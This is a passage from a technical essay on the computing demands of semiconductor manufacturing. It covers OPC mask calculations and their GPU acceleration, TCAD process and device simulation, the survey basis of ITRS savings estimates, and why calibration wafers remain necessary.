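| Intel | All tapeout computing, 45 nm to 14 nm | 29.87 times as much | Company's own count |
| IBM Research | One OPC run | Over a week on about 2,000 cores | Typical figure |
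| NVIDIA | One full set of masks | 30 million CPU hours or more | Vendor's estimate |

Thirty million hours is about 3,400 years. NVIDIA does not define a CPU hour, but its other figures suggest it means an hour on a single processor core. The company says mask calculations use tens of billions of CPU hours a year, but 40,000 servers running all year provide only 350 million server-hours. With 100 cores each, those servers would provide 35 billion core-hours.

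IBM's figures give a similar order of magnitude. A week on 2,000 cores is 336,000 core-hours, and IBM Research says a typical chip has well over 50 layers, all needing OPC. Fifty such runs would take about 17 million core-hours. The agreement is only rough, because simple layers need fewer than 336,000 core-hours and the hardest ones need more.

Demand has kept growing since the 14 nm node. Krishnapura, Achuthan and colleagues (2025), in *IT@Intel Data Center Strategy*, report a 631-fold increase in Intel's tapeout environment. If they count from the same starting point as Intel's earlier figure, the environment grew another 21-fold in about a decade, or roughly a third each year. That fits the 30 to 40% annual growth in computing needs that Intel expects across its data centres.

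### Simulating on a fixed grid

Word and Zhang's projection did not come true, partly because OPC programs changed how they calculate the image. Down to the 65 nm node, the most efficient programs used sparse simulation, which calculates the brightness only at chosen points along the edges. When a new node doubles the number of shapes in an area, the number of points doubles. If the program adds up the effect of each nearby shape, the time per point doubles too, because twice as many shapes lie within optical range. The total computing time then quadruples at every node and grows 64-fold over the three steps from 65 to 22 nm, even if no layer or effect is added to the model.

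Dense simulation, like Brion's pixel method, calculates the image on a regular grid that covers the whole chip. The resolution limit determines how fine that grid has to be. The shortest period in the image is the wavelength divided by twice the numerical aperture, and two grid points per period are enough to capture a wave. The coarsest usable grid is therefore:

spacing = wavelength / (4 × numerical aperture)

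For an immersion scanner this is 193 nm / (4 × 1.35), or about 36 nm, at both the 45 nm and 22 nm nodes.

The program divides the layout into square frames and applies a fast Fourier transform to each, which turns convolution into a single multiplication per frequency. For a frame of 1,000 by 1,000 points and a kernel of 100 by 100, direct convolution would take 10 billion multiplications, and Fourier transforms would take roughly a hundredth as many. According to Word and Zhang, the time per frame stays constant from node to node and the number of frames rises only slightly.

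Abdo, Stobert and colleagues (2008) found that the run times of dense and sparse simulation both depended heavily on the design. Word and Zhang recommended dense simulation first for crowded layers, such as gates and the lowest wiring, and sparse simulation for vias, the small vertical connections between wiring layers.

For EUV at an aperture of 0.33, the spacing is 13.5 / (4 × 0.33), or about 10 nm, so the same area needs 12 times as many points.

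### Demand against the price of computing

Whether a chipmaker pays more for mask calculations depends on two rates. If demand grows by a factor d from one node to the next and the price of a given calculation falls by a factor p, then:

new bill = old bill × d / p

Better algorithms reduce d, and cheaper hardware raises p. If demand triples while the price halves, the bill rises by half.

Intel's figures allow a rough estimate of d/p. A 29.87-fold rise over three node steps gives a d of about 3.1. For p, *High Performance Computing for Silicon Design* (Nallapa, Austin and colleagues, 2009) reports internal tests of OPC on successive Intel servers between May 2006 and February 2009. Thirty servers of the oldest model took 11 minutes 41 seconds, and six of the newest took 10 minutes 25 seconds. If the workload was the same, each new server was 5.6 times as fast as an old one. That gives a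 p of about 3.5 over two years, Intel's interval between nodes at the time. d/p is then about 0.9, so Intel would have needed slightly fewer servers at each new node.

This p is measured in servers rather than dollars, and it comes from the beginning of the period that d covers. It also leaves out software licences, which may be much of the bill. In chip design, Intel spends about $4 on software licences for every $1 on servers. The ratio may differ for mask software, but a chipmaker that compares only hardware prices could badly misjudge its costs.

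The speed at which a conventional processor runs a single thread, or one sequence of instructions, rose by more than 50% a year from 1986 to 2003 but by less than 4% a year from 2015 to 2017, according to figures that Mukhopadhyay and colleagues cite. Processor manufacturers added more cores instead, which suits OPC because its work is easy to divide. IBM (2025) ran a layer of a 2 nm design on up to 19,800 cores, and the main part of the calculation sped up almost in proportion to the number of cores. Adding cores makes the calculation faster but not cheaper, because twice as many cores for half the time cost the same.

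### Why faster imaging was not enough

GPUs offered a way to raise p again, and D2S had already used them for full-chip inverse lithography in 2019. For OPC, most earlier work moved only the image simulation to the GPU, which limited the gain. Gene Amdahl described the reason in 1967. If a fraction f of a program's running time becomes s times faster and the rest stays the same, the whole program speeds up by:

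1 / ((1 − f) + f / s)

In OPC, imaging often takes about half the time, so f is 0.5. Making imaging 10 times faster speeds up the whole program by a factor of 1.8. Even if imaging took no time, the program would run only twice as fast. For a 50-fold gain, the parts that stay at their old speed can take up no more than 2% of the original time.

Mukhopadhyay and colleagues cite a 2024 system that ran 5.3 times as fast when only its simulation moved to GPUs. By Amdahl's formula, simulation must have taken at least 81% of the system's original running time. The system left out mask-rule checks and other polygon operations that production software must perform, so a complete program would have gained less.

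### Moving polygons to the GPU

A GPU runs thousands of threads in groups, and the threads in a group work best when they all perform the same instruction on neighbouring data. Fourier transforms fit this pattern well, but polygon operations do not, because shapes differ in size and number of edges, and the data for two crossing edges may be far apart in memory.

OPC software constantly merges, subtracts and intersects polygons, and the slowest part is finding where edges cross. On a conventional processor, the program usually sweeps an imaginary line up the layout and keeps an ordered list of the edges it touches. This is efficient because the program only has to check neighbours in the list for crossings. But each step depends on the list from the one before, so thousands of threads cannot easily share the work. The threads could instead compare every pair of edges independently, but a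 million edges form about 500 billion pairs.

NVIDIA's cuLitho library searches the layout with a tree of boxes. It gives each shape a single number by interleaving the binary digits of its two coordinates. A shape at position (5, 3), or (101, 011) in binary, gets the number 100111. Shapes that are close together usually get similar numbers, so sorting the numbers, which GPUs do quickly, puts neighbours near each other. The program then repeatedly splits the sorted list into smaller groups and draws a box around each group. To find the neighbours of an edge, a thread starts with the largest box and skips every box the search area does not touch. Many threads can search the tree at once.

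Checking mask rules in parallel creates another difficulty. Suppose two edges are 20 nm apart, the minimum gap is 16 nm, and OPC would move each edge 3 nm towards the other. Either move alone leaves a legal gap of 17 nm, but both together leave 14 nm, which is too small. A conventional program avoids this conflict by moving one edge at a time, but the order of the moves can make the corrections to a symmetrical pattern uneven. In cuLitho, the threads avoid the conflict by sharing information about their planned moves, which also keeps symmetrical patterns symmetrical.

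In NVIDIA's tests, the GPU versions ran 34 times as fast for polygon operations, 33 times for mask-rule checks, 165 times for neighbour searches and 176 times for extracting and measuring the printed outlines. The data also had to stay on the GPU between steps, because frequent transfers would cancel much of the gain. An H200 GPU can read its own memory at 4.3 terabytes per second, but the usual link to the rest of the computer carries only 0.128 terabytes per second.

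Curved masks make the geometry harder still. A program can find the gap between two parallel straight edges with one subtraction, but the shortest distance between two smooth curves has no simple formula, so the program has to approximate it in repeated steps. SemiWiki's *GPU-native mask rule checking eliminates the curvilinear mask rule check bottleneck* (2026) describes a Siemens method that reorganizes this calculation for GPUs and runs 14 to 37 times as fast as on conventional processors. Here, too, the company that sells the software measured the speedup.

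### Machine learning as a first guess

A neural network can also shorten OPC by predicting the corrected mask. Early networks generated the final mask directly, with mixed results. *Large Scale VLSI Mask Optimization* (Yu, 2023) compares three programs on four test layouts. The network GAN-OPC took 293 seconds on average, against 1,466 seconds for the commercial program Calibre, but its printing error was 43% larger. A later network, DAMO, took 363 seconds, and its printing error was 11% smaller than Calibre's.

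NVIDIA uses its network only to choose a better starting point for OPC. The network receives the intended pattern, its simulated image and a map of how the image would respond to changes in the mask. NVIDIA trained it on masks that conventional OPC had corrected over 16 rounds, and penalized predictions that differed from those masks or printed badly in simulation. The software converts the prediction into movements of the original straight edges, and ordinary OPC then finishes the correction. A poor prediction therefore makes the correction take longer, but the physical model still checks every edge.

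The network halved the number of rounds, but the whole program became only 1.7 times as fast because some of the work happens outside the rounds. On 25 EUV layouts, cuLitho alone was on average 34 times as fast as the conventional program, and cuLitho with the network was 57 times as fast.

The 57-fold figure excludes training time. Mukhopadhyay and colleagues treat training as a one-time step because a chipmaker can reuse the network for designs with the same OPC model and type of layout. But engineers recalibrate the OPC model as the process changes during development, and they may then have to retrain the network.

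### The wafer test at imec

Mukhopadhyay and colleagues also tested whether the extra computing capacity could produce better wafers. Seven of the paper's eleven authors work at NVIDIA and four at imec, which ran the wafer experiments.

The team corrected two wiring layers from imec's 3 nm process, with pitches of 28 to 36 nm, for a single EUV exposure. The layouts covered 22 mm² in total, less than 3% of a full scanner field. The conventional program corrected each mask for best focus only, while the GPU program simulated three focus settings (best focus and one on either side) and used a compromise among them. Imec printed wafers with both kinds of mask. The team took 7,350 electron-microscope images and extracted about 1.5 million line-width measurements from them.

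At best focus, the two masks printed about equally well. When the focus was 45 nm off in one direction, some isolated lines from the conventional mask narrowed or broke, while the same lines from the GPU mask survived. The GPU mask increased the average range of usable focus from 59 to 80 nm, which the team describes as a 35% better process window. The average width error across focus settings fell 19%, from 3.7 to 3.0 nm.

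The paper's summary describes the second result as a 19% better edge placement error, but the wafer measurements were of width. If both edges of a line print 3 nm too far to the right, each has an edge placement error of 3 nm, but the line's width is still correct. The team did calculate edge placement errors in simulation, and those errors improved by a factor of 1.6 on average.

The better focus range came from correcting for several focus settings. Conventional processors can do the same calculation, but the team thought it would cost too much and did not run it on them. The experiment therefore shows what a chipmaker can gain from more computation per mask, which GPUs make affordable, but not that a GPU produces a better mask from the same calculation.

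Correcting for one focus error often made another worse, so engineers also had to add special rules. They pulled line ends back by 1 nm, stopped the software from moving the sides of short lines to fix their ends, and exempted lines near wide power lines from some corrections. The team measured patterns in the resist, before etching, and did not test working circuits or count how many test wafers the method might save.

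### Production use and where the savings went

TSMC is the clearest case of production use. In NVIDIA's March 2024 announcement, TSMC's chief executive, C.C. Wei, said, "We are moving NVIDIA cuLitho into production at TSMC". The two companies had measured a 45-fold speedup on curved masks and nearly 60-fold on right-angled ones. Later that year, an NVIDIA post still described the move as under way. Neither statement gives the number of layers or the share of TSMC's masks involved, so it is uncertain how widely TSMC uses cuLitho.

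The savings in money and power are much smaller than the gains in speed. For a factory that processes 30 full-field layers a day, Mukhopadhyay and colleagues calculate that 353 GPU systems could replace 40,690 conventional servers. Power would fall from 37.6 to 2.9 MW, and the computing cost per layer would fall by a factor of 5.7. They compare NVIDIA's H200, which became available in 2024, with AMD processors from 2021. Buehler-Garcia, whose company works with NVIDIA on the same software, reports a much smaller power saving: one H200 system draws 4.3 kW, compared with 8.6 kW for 20 conventional ones.

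In the imec experiment, a harder calculation used up part of the saving. With the neural network, cuLitho was 57 times as fast as the conventional program when it corrected for one focus setting, but 24 times as fast when it corrected for three, so the harder calculation took 2.4 times as long. If cost rises in proportion to time, d is 2.4 and p is 5.7, and the bill falls to 42% of its old level. One more node with 3.1-fold growth, as Intel had earlier, would raise the bill to 130% of that old level.

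TSMC has reported higher throughput, shorter cycle times and lower power needs, but not a smaller budget for mask calculations. NVIDIA thinks it matters more that GPUs make previously impractical calculations possible, and it expects leading chipmakers to use GPUs for inverse lithography and curved masks. Intel used earlier improvements partly to save time, and its tapeout time fell from 25 days for its first 65 nm processor to 10 days for its first 45 nm processor.

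Faster OPC also helps during process development, because engineers have to correct the masks again after many changes in the fab. But it shortens only part of each learning cycle. Suppose OPC takes 7 days, making the masks takes 13, and the test wafers spend 75 days in the fab. Reducing OPC to a few hours would shorten the 95-day cycle by about 7%.

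## Simulating transistors and their manufacture

A mask controls where a pattern goes on the wafer, but a transistor's behaviour also depends on what lies beneath the surface. Engineers fire boron, phosphorus or arsenic atoms, called dopants, into the silicon to change how it conducts. Dopants spread whenever the wafer is hot, and their final positions affect how much current the transistor carries and how much it leaks. Technology computer-aided design (TCAD) simulates both the manufacturing steps and the finished transistor.

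TCAD combines process simulation and device simulation. A process simulator takes a recipe (implant energies, temperatures, times and gases) and calculates the layers and dopant concentrations it will produce. A device simulator takes that structure, applies voltages and calculates the currents. The best-known early programs, SUPREM for processes and PISCES for devices, both came from Stanford University.

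### From a recipe to a structure

A process simulator divides a slice of the wafer into a mesh of points and follows the dopants through each step. For heating steps it solves the diffusion equation:

∂C/∂t = ∂/∂x (D ∂C/∂x)

Here C is the dopant concentration, x the depth, t the time and D the diffusivity, which measures how fast the dopant spreads. Dopant atoms move at random, so more of them leave a crowded region than enter it.

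If D is constant, the dopant spreads over a distance of about 2√(Dt), called the diffusion length. For a diffusivity of 10⁻¹⁴ cm²/s and one hour of heating:

2 × √(10⁻¹⁴ cm²/s × 3,600 s) = 1.2 × 10⁻⁵ cm = 120 nm

If the true diffusivity is 20% higher, the diffusion length is 131 nm, so the prediction is off by about 11 nm.

The error in the transistor can be larger, because the depth that matters is often that of the junction, where the new dopant becomes scarcer than the opposite type already in the wafer. Suppose the concentration stays at 10²⁰ atoms per cubic centimetre at the surface and the wafer started with 10¹⁷ of the opposite type. The junction then lies 2.33 diffusion lengths down, at 279 nm, and the same 20% error moves it by 27 nm.

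Diffusivity also rises steeply with temperature. For a typical dopant at 1,000 °C, a 10-degree increase raises it by about 28%. Even a perfect model would therefore misplace the junction if the furnace ran slightly hot.

ITRS's *Modeling and Simulation* (2003) set a target for 2003 of predicting the sideways position of junctions to within 2.3 nm. By then, chipmakers had replaced long furnace steps with anneals lasting seconds or less, which shortened the diffusion length and so reduced the error in predicting it. But short anneals are harder to model. Dopants move with the help of missing or extra silicon atoms, and implantation creates many of both, so the diffusivity changes during the anneal. The simulator has to solve several linked equations for changes whose speeds differ by orders of magnitude. Lorenz, in *TCAD Challenges and some Fraunhofer Solutions* (2011), describes an arsenic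 model that tracks active atoms, clusters of four arsenic atoms around a missing silicon atom, and a separate silicon-arsenic compound.

Process simulators also predict how oxide grows on hot silicon. The standard starting point is a formula that Bruce Deal and Andrew Grove published in 1965:

x² + Ax = B(t + τ)

Here x is the oxide thickness, A and B depend on the temperature and gas, and τ accounts for any oxide already there at the start. Thin oxide grows at a steady rate, set by the reaction at the silicon surface. Once the oxide is thick, oxygen has to diffuse through it to reach the silicon, and growing an oxide twice as thick takes about four times as long. Oxidation also pushes extra silicon atoms into the wafer, which makes boron diffuse faster. Because one step can alter the result of another, engineers simulate the whole sequence.

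### From a structure to a current

A device simulator calculates three quantities at every mesh point: the electric potential ψ, the density of electrons n, and the density of holes p. (Holes are missing electrons that behave like positive charges.) Poisson's equation relates the potential to the charge:

∇·(ε∇ψ) = −q(p − n + N_D − N_A)

The two continuity equations keep count of the carriers:

∂n/∂t = (1/q) ∇·J_n − R

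∂p/∂t = −(1/q) ∇·J_p − R

N_D and N_A are the concentrations of the two types of dopant, which come from the process simulator. The other symbols are the permittivity ε, the elementary charge q, the current densities J, and the net rate R at which electrons and holes recombine. For electrons, the current is:

J_n = q μ_n n E + q D_n ∇n

The first term is drift, in which the field E pulls the electrons along at a speed set by their mobility μ_n. The second is diffusion from crowded regions to emptier ones. Holes follow a similar equation.

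The carriers affect the potential, which moves the carriers, so the program must find a solution to all the equations at once. In 1964 Hermann Gummel of Bell Labs published a way to do this by solving one equation at a time and repeating the cycle until the answers stop changing.

A second difficulty was that carrier densities change extremely fast with voltage. With no current flowing at room temperature, the electron density rises by a factor of 2.7 for every 26 millivolts. If two neighbouring mesh points differ by 100 millivolts, the density at one is 48 times that at the other. The obvious numerical method assumes that the density changes in a straight line between the points. Here it gives a ratio of about −3 instead of 48, which would mean a negative number of electrons. Engineers could avoid such results by keeping neighbouring points within 52 millivolts of each other, but that required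 a very fine mesh wherever the field was strong.

Gummel and his colleague Donald Scharfetter solved this problem in 1969 while simulating a Read diode, a microwave device with very strong fields. They assumed that the current and the field, rather than the slope of the density, stay constant between two points. The current equation then has an exact solution:

J = (q D_n / h) [B(Δ) n₂ − B(−Δ) n₁], where B(u) = u / (eᵘ − 1)

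Here h is the distance between the points, and Δ is the potential at point 2 minus the potential at point 1, in units of 26 millivolts. For the example above, the formula gives the correct ratio of 48. With no field, B equals 1 and only diffusion remains. In a strong field, the result depends almost entirely on the density at the point the electrons come from. The method made much coarser meshes usable without a faster computer, and device simulators still use it.

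### From Stanford to commercial software

The first version of SUPREM, released in 1977, calculated only how dopant concentration varied with depth. As transistors shrank, dopants that spread sideways under the gate began to matter, and later versions added a second dimension. PISCES, from the 1980s, was two-dimensional from the start. Engineers used such programs to study problems like latch-up, in which neighbouring regions of a chip accidentally form a switch that short-circuits the power supply. They could move the regions apart in the simulator to find the spacing that prevented it.

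Technology Modeling Associates, founded in 1979, sold commercial versions of both programs. Avant!, where Rieger and Stirniman worked on OPC, bought the company in 1998. Synopsys then bought Avant! in 2002 and the Swiss TCAD company ISE in 2004, and now sells process and device simulators under the name Sentaurus. Its rival Silvaco also built its tools on Stanford's programs.

Much of the physics still comes from public research. Lorenz, who works at the Fraunhofer institute IISB in Germany, reports that diffusion models from projects with industry and universities went into Sentaurus Process. This research depends on funding as well as computers, and faster processors cannot make up for models that have not been developed. ITRS's *Modeling and Simulation* (2011) called the shortage of research money more severe than the technical challenges, and it postponed several goals from the previous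 edition because too little of the research had been done.

### What chipmakers used it for

The most detailed evidence on use comes from a 2008 survey that ITRS ran among TCAD users. JEITA's *モデリング＆シミュレーション* (2008), a report from the Japanese electronics industry association, breaks down the 63 answers from Japan. Respondents could name up to three situations in which TCAD had helped:

| Where TCAD had helped | Share of answers |
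|---|---|
| Developing the next generation of technology | 22% |
| Developing variants of existing products | 19% |
| Optimization | 19% |
| Understanding a physical effect | 16% |
| Detailed design | 10% |
| Identifying technical problems | 6% |
| Analysing defects and yield | 5% |
| Finding ideas | 3% |

Much of this work helps engineers decide what to try or understand what went wrong, so counting avoided experiments can miss some of its value. In the survey, replacing experiments made up only 10% of the answers about what users hoped to gain from TCAD. Finding the causes of defects and poor yield made up 19%, far more than its share of past successes.

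Users also complained about the programs, most often about unnatural simulation results (39% of answers), followed by complicated input formats (18%).

TCAD can also compare transistors that no factory can yet make. Lorenz's institute simulated conventional transistors, two kinds built on an insulating layer, and FinFETs, whose channel is an upright fin of silicon. No design was best on both current and switching delay at every level of leakage. The simulations suggested the speed targets in the 2007 roadmap were too ambitious, even assuming the metal contacts added no resistance.

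Engineers also use simulation to study small variations. ITRS's *Modeling and Simulation* (2009) points out that they would find it very difficult, if not impossible, to make a transistor with a chosen nanometre-scale error or a chosen number of dopant atoms in its channel. In a simulator they can change one of these at a time. In Lorenz's simulations, for example, focus errors spread evenly around zero produced a lopsided distribution of gate lengths, which in one type of transistor also made the distribution of switching voltages lopsided.

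### Where the 35% and 37% savings came from

The best direct estimate of what TCAD saves also comes from ITRS. Lorenz cites the 2009 edition as estimating that, in best-practice cases, TCAD would cut development cost by 35% and development time by 37% in 2011. He says the estimates are based on a survey of industrial users. But they are partly a forecast, and earlier editions defined the saving differently.

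JEITA (2009) explains how the figures entered the roadmap. Japanese members wanted the roadmap to state TCAD's economic value, but ITRS at first refused because the members had no numbers to support it. So in 2002 the members surveyed more than 70 engineers and managers at about ten Japanese companies, who estimated that simulation had reduced development time by 26%, the number of wafer lots by 30% and the number of process options by 34%. These averages covered only the "most impressively successful cases".

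The roadmap's figures were higher than these averages from the start, as the table shows. ITRS's *Modeling and Simulation* (2007) describes its figure as a potential saving.

| Source | What the figure describes | Cost | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| ITRS, 2003 edition | Reduction due to TCAD, 2003–05 | 35% | |
| ITRS, 2003 edition | Reduction due to TCAD, 2006–09 | 40% | |
| ITRS, 2007 edition | Potential reduction "if TCAD is appropriately used", 2007–15 | 40% | |
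| JEITA, 2008 survey | Reported for successful cases, 2008 | 27% | 30% |
| JEITA, 2008 survey | Hoped for by 2012 | 37% | 39% |
| ITRS, 2009 edition | Best-practice cases, 2011 | 35% | 37% |

The last row comes from the two above it. ITRS took the savings that users reported for 2008 and the savings they hoped for by 2012, then drew a straight line between them. For 2011, three-quarters of the way along, the line gives:

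cost: 27% + 0.75 × (37% − 27%) = 34.5%

time: 30% + 0.75 × (39% − 30%) = 36.75%

These figures round to the 35% and 37% in the roadmap. So users had reported savings of only about 27% and 30%, and the rest was expected improvement. The 2009 edition gives slightly higher averages for 2008, about 30% and 32%. The 2011 edition did not repeat the survey to check whether the expected improvement had occurred, and the list of tables in ITRS's *Modeling and Simulation* (2013) no longer includes the table of savings.

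The 2008 survey had some strengths. It was anonymous, drew more than 130 valid answers from all ITRS regions, and excluded TCAD developers. ITRS also argues that the answers understate what TCAD could achieve, because some respondents knew little about using it properly.

But the questions covered only successes. Suppose a company uses TCAD in ten projects, saving 30% of the cost in three and nothing in the other seven. The company would report a saving of 30%, although the average over all ten is 9%.

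The average also gives every answer the same weight. If one engineer saves 60% on a $1 million project and another saves 10% on a $100 million project, the average of their answers is 35%, but together they save 10.5% of the money.

The survey also had no question about whole nodes. Respondents judged "development/analysis time" in cases they chose themselves, which could include a product variant or the analysis of one defect. According to ITRS, much of the time and cost of a new technology goes into making the steps work together rather than into developing each one. If a task takes a quarter of the schedule, doing it in 30% less time shortens the whole schedule by at most 7.5%.

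Finally, the respondents had to guess how long the work would have taken without simulation, since companies don't develop the same process both with and without it. ITRS received answers through two channels and treats the close agreement between the two sets as a sign that the results are statistically valid. The agreement makes a chance result less likely, but both groups could have overestimated the savings in the same way.

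The survey gives a rare estimate of how many physical trials simulation avoided. Japanese users reported 27–28% fewer trial wafers and trial runs in their successful cases. The same weaknesses apply to this estimate, but a reduction of roughly a quarter is plausible in favourable cases, which means engineers still ran most of the trials even where simulation worked well.

JEITA found that the reported savings had not grown between 2002 and 2008, although computers had become much faster. Workstation speed had risen 1.8-fold a year since 1990, according to the 2003 roadmap, and even at 1.4-fold a year it would have risen 7.5-fold in six years. JEITA attributes this to simulation improving at the same pace as the technology it had to simulate. It adds that the absolute saving had probably grown, because each product cost more to develop.

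### One transistor, 20,000 processor cores

The computing needed to simulate a single transistor has grown greatly. Stettler and Krishnapura (2016), both of Intel, describe the change in *Moore's Law – Not Dead – and Intel's Use of HPC to Keep it Alive*. Until about 2006, it was enough to simulate a two-dimensional cross-section using classical physics, which took minutes to hours on a desktop workstation. Intel's newer transistors have three-dimensional shapes, and a single stray atom can disturb the current in the smallest future devices.

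At that size, electrons behave noticeably like waves, and the simulator has to solve Schrödinger's equation, the basic equation of quantum mechanics, for a structure made of individual atoms. Intel used NEMO5, a program from Purdue University. To see how a transistor switches, engineers need the current at ten or more voltages. For one device Intel tested, calculating the current at ten voltages would have taken nearly 15 years on one processor core, but it took about a day on 20,000 cores.

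If the work had divided perfectly, 20,000 cores would have finished in 6.6 hours. They took a day, which is a speedup of about 5,500 over one core, or about 27% of the ideal. Large parallel calculations usually lose some time because processors have to exchange data and wait for one another.

Intel built a cluster of 31,104 cores for its TCAD team. It drew 0.6 megawatts and ranked 81st among the world's supercomputers in June 2015. The whole machine could calculate about 1.6 curves of this size a day, so comparing 100 designs would take about two months, close to the time a test batch spends in the fab. Such a detailed simulation is therefore more useful for understanding a few important cases than for searching through many designs, for which engineers still need simpler models.

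Stettler and Krishnapura call the feedback loop between chips and computers a "symbiotic relationship". Their example shows that this kind of simulation needs very large computers, since no workstation could have produced the curve in a useful time. They do not report how many test wafers the simulations saved or whether new transistors reached production sooner.

More processors also help only if the software can use them. The 2009 roadmap warned that programmers would have to redesign most TCAD solvers to use the extra cores in new processors.

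### Faster models that learn from slower ones

Engineers can replace a slow simulation with a surrogate, a fast model trained to imitate it. They run the full simulator for many combinations of, for example, implant dose, temperature and gate length, then train a neural network to predict the resulting currents. The idea is older than the current interest in machine learning. According to the ITRS, by 2009 factories were using simple models derived from TCAD runs to adjust later process steps when an earlier one drifted.

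Surrogates save time when engineers need to evaluate many designs. Suppose one simulation takes 30 minutes and training the network takes 5,000 simulations, or 2,500 hours of computing. If the trained network takes a millisecond per design, it can evaluate a million designs in 17 minutes, while the simulator would take 57 years on the same computer. For a study of only 200 designs, running the simulator directly would take 100 hours, far less than the 2,500 hours of simulation needed to train the network.

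The network also copies the simulator's errors and adds its own, especially for designs unlike those in its training data. After a search, engineers can rerun the best candidates in the full simulator to catch the errors the network added, but not those it learned from the simulator.

Machine learning is also changing simulations of individual atoms, which engineers use to study how films grow, how surfaces react and how atoms arrange themselves where two materials meet. The usual accurate method, density functional theory, calculates the forces on atoms from the behaviour of their electrons. In its standard form, the computing time grows with the cube of the number of atoms, so simulating 20,000 atoms takes a million times as long as simulating 200.

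A machine-learned force field is trained on accurate calculations for small groups of atoms. It then predicts the force on each atom from the positions of its neighbours, so simulating 100 times as many atoms takes only about 100 times as long. Synopsys offers such force fields in its atomic-scale simulator, QuantumATK. These force fields allow larger and longer simulations of manufacturing steps, but they predict only how atoms move, so engineers still need a device simulator to calculate the current through a transistor.

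Companies now also combine TCAD with cost models to choose between manufacturing routes before they build anything. TechInsights' *Cost, Cycle Time, and Carbon-Aware TCAD Development of New Technologies* describes how the equipment maker Tokyo Electron compared two ways of making transistors stacked one above the other, either both in a single stack or one after the other. In the models, the second route had 3% lower performance, used 6% more power and cost 15.3% more. The comparison shows how simulation can inform a decision, but it doesn't show how accurate the estimates were, and TechInsights sells the cost software.

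According to SemiWiki, research and development for the 3 nm and 2 nm generations costs nearly $10 billion per node, so cutting that by even 1% would save almost $100 million. SemiWiki describes development as starting with simulation, after which chipmakers build test chips.

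## Why test wafers were still needed

Even in the successful cases that TCAD users described in the 2008 survey, engineers ran most of their trial wafers. One reason is that engineers need wafers to calibrate the simulators, often again after the process changes. Wafers also reveal faults that nobody had thought to include in the model.

### Calibrating an OPC model

To fit the resist part of an OPC model, engineers start with a test mask that carries lines and gaps of many sizes, line ends and corners. They print it, measure the patterns with an electron microscope, and let software find the parameters that minimize the root-mean-square (RMS) error:

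RMS error = √[(1/N) Σ (predicted width − measured width)²]

Here N is the number of measurements. Engineers then test the model on patterns they left out of the fit, because it can be less accurate on those. De Bisschop reports that a model for a 20 nm wiring layer predicted 96% of the gaps between the ends of trenches to within 2.5 nm of the measurement when the gaps were part of the fit, but only 85% when they were not.

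A low average error can also hide a serious failure. If 999 patterns are off by 1 nm and one is off by 20 nm, the RMS error is only 1.2 nm. That one pattern could occur thousands of times on a chip.

For another model, of lines printed by immersion lithography, De Bisschop's team measured 3,920 patterns, then looked for a smaller set that would work nearly as well. They described each pattern by properties of its calculated image, such as the highest and lowest brightness near an edge, and picked patterns spread evenly over the range of these properties. A model fitted to 146 patterns had an RMS error about 10% larger than the original model's, and all the models tested had errors between 1.6 and 1.8 nm.

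Measuring fewer patterns saves microscope time but hardly any wafers. Even if each test pattern took up a square 100 µm wide, all 3,920 would cover less than 5% of a scanner field.

Rigorous simulators need fewer patterns because their equations already describe much of the resist's chemistry. *Calibration of physical resist models for simulation of extreme ultraviolet lithography* (2011) describes an EUV model that was fitted to 12 patterns, with an RMS error of about 1.0 nm, and then checked on many others. Semiconductor Digest describes a similar exercise in which fitting the model took 2 to 10 hours of computing. Engineers first have to print and measure the wafers, so a faster computer would save little of the total time.

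Calibration also takes a lot of skilled work. De Bisschop warns that a few percent of bad measurements can spoil the whole model, so his team looked at microscope images of every pattern and corrected misplaced measurements by hand. Line ends vary more than straight lines, so they need more measurements. If single measurements scatter by 3 nm, engineers must average nine of them to reduce the uncertainty to 1 nm.

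Width measurements alone can also mislead. In one of De Bisschop's test patterns, a line end faced the side of another line across a gap that printed very close to its 70 nm target. The line end had pulled back by almost 10 nm, but the other line had moved towards it by a similar amount, so the gap stayed nearly the same. Engineers could see the fault only by comparing the full printed outline with the design. *SegSEM* (2026), which proposes a way to extract such outlines from microscope images, calls them indispensable for accurate OPC models.

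### Why a new resist needs a new fit

If a model leaves out some effect, the fit compensates for it as well as it can, so the fitted parameters describe more than the resist. According to De Bisschop, engineers have usually let the resist parameters absorb errors in the mask and the effect of the laser's spread of wavelengths. If a mask shop writes every line slightly too wide and the model assumes a perfect mask, the fit can still reproduce the measured widths by shifting the resist threshold. But if the shop later fixes its error, the predictions become wrong, even though the resist is the same.

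De Bisschop considers a model reliable only for the films, resist process, scanner settings and mask type used in its calibration. Films under the resist reflect light back into it, so a new film changes the image, and a new resist reacts differently to the same image. Etching then changes the pattern again. The etch for imec's 20 nm wiring layer was meant to narrow the trenches by 15 nm, but the actual change depended on the pattern.

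Engineers still do this work for new materials. *Improving OPC model accuracy of dry resist for low k1 EUV patterning* (Xu, Gillijns and colleagues, 2024) examines a model for a resist that needs no liquid processing, using a wiring layer with a 32 nm pitch. In the NVIDIA–imec experiment, Mukhopadhyay and colleagues used an OPC model calibrated for one type of EUV scanner.

A calibrated model is most reliable when it interpolates. If engineers have measured lines 40, 60 and 80 nm wide, they can expect a good prediction for a 70 nm line printed in the same way. The model can lose this reliability for assist features, even on the same wafer, because they are narrower than anything in the usual calibration set. De Bisschop calls predicting whether they will print "a significant extrapolation". Engineers need a separate model for this, fitted to observations of which assist features printed.

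### Calibrating a transistor simulator

TCAD needs calibration for similar reasons. To calibrate a process simulator, engineers can sputter away the surface of a test wafer, count the dopant atoms at each depth, and adjust the diffusion parameters until the simulated profile matches the measured one. They then fit the device simulator to currents measured in finished transistors. Semiconductor Engineering's *Automate And Speed Up TCAD Calibration With Expert Modules*, an article promoting Synopsys' software, says the default parameters are often not accurate enough for quantitative predictions.

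Several sets of parameters may fit the same measurement. Suppose a transistor has a resistance of 1,000 ohms. In one model, the channel accounts for 800 ohms and the contacts for 200. In another, the split is 700 and 300. If engineers halve the channel length, and with it the channel's resistance, the first model predicts 600 ohms and the second 650. Measuring transistors of two different lengths would show which model is right.

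A new channel material makes prediction harder, because measurements of the old material may not be enough to work out the new one's properties. Engineers can still use physics to identify designs that look promising. Synopsys describes engineers starting with uncertain models that are good enough for comparing designs, then recalibrating them as test data arrive.

### Faults that engineers found on wafers

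De Bisschop reports that printed wafers usually show weak spots that the simulated check of the corrected layout missed.

In one case, his team compared two corrections of the same wiring pattern that differed mainly in their assist features. The two printed almost equally well in focus, but with the focus 60 nm off, one left resist in trenches that should have been clear. The standard OPC model had not predicted this because it calculated the brightness only in the middle of the resist. A second model, which calculated the brightness closer to the bottom, matched the wafer much better.

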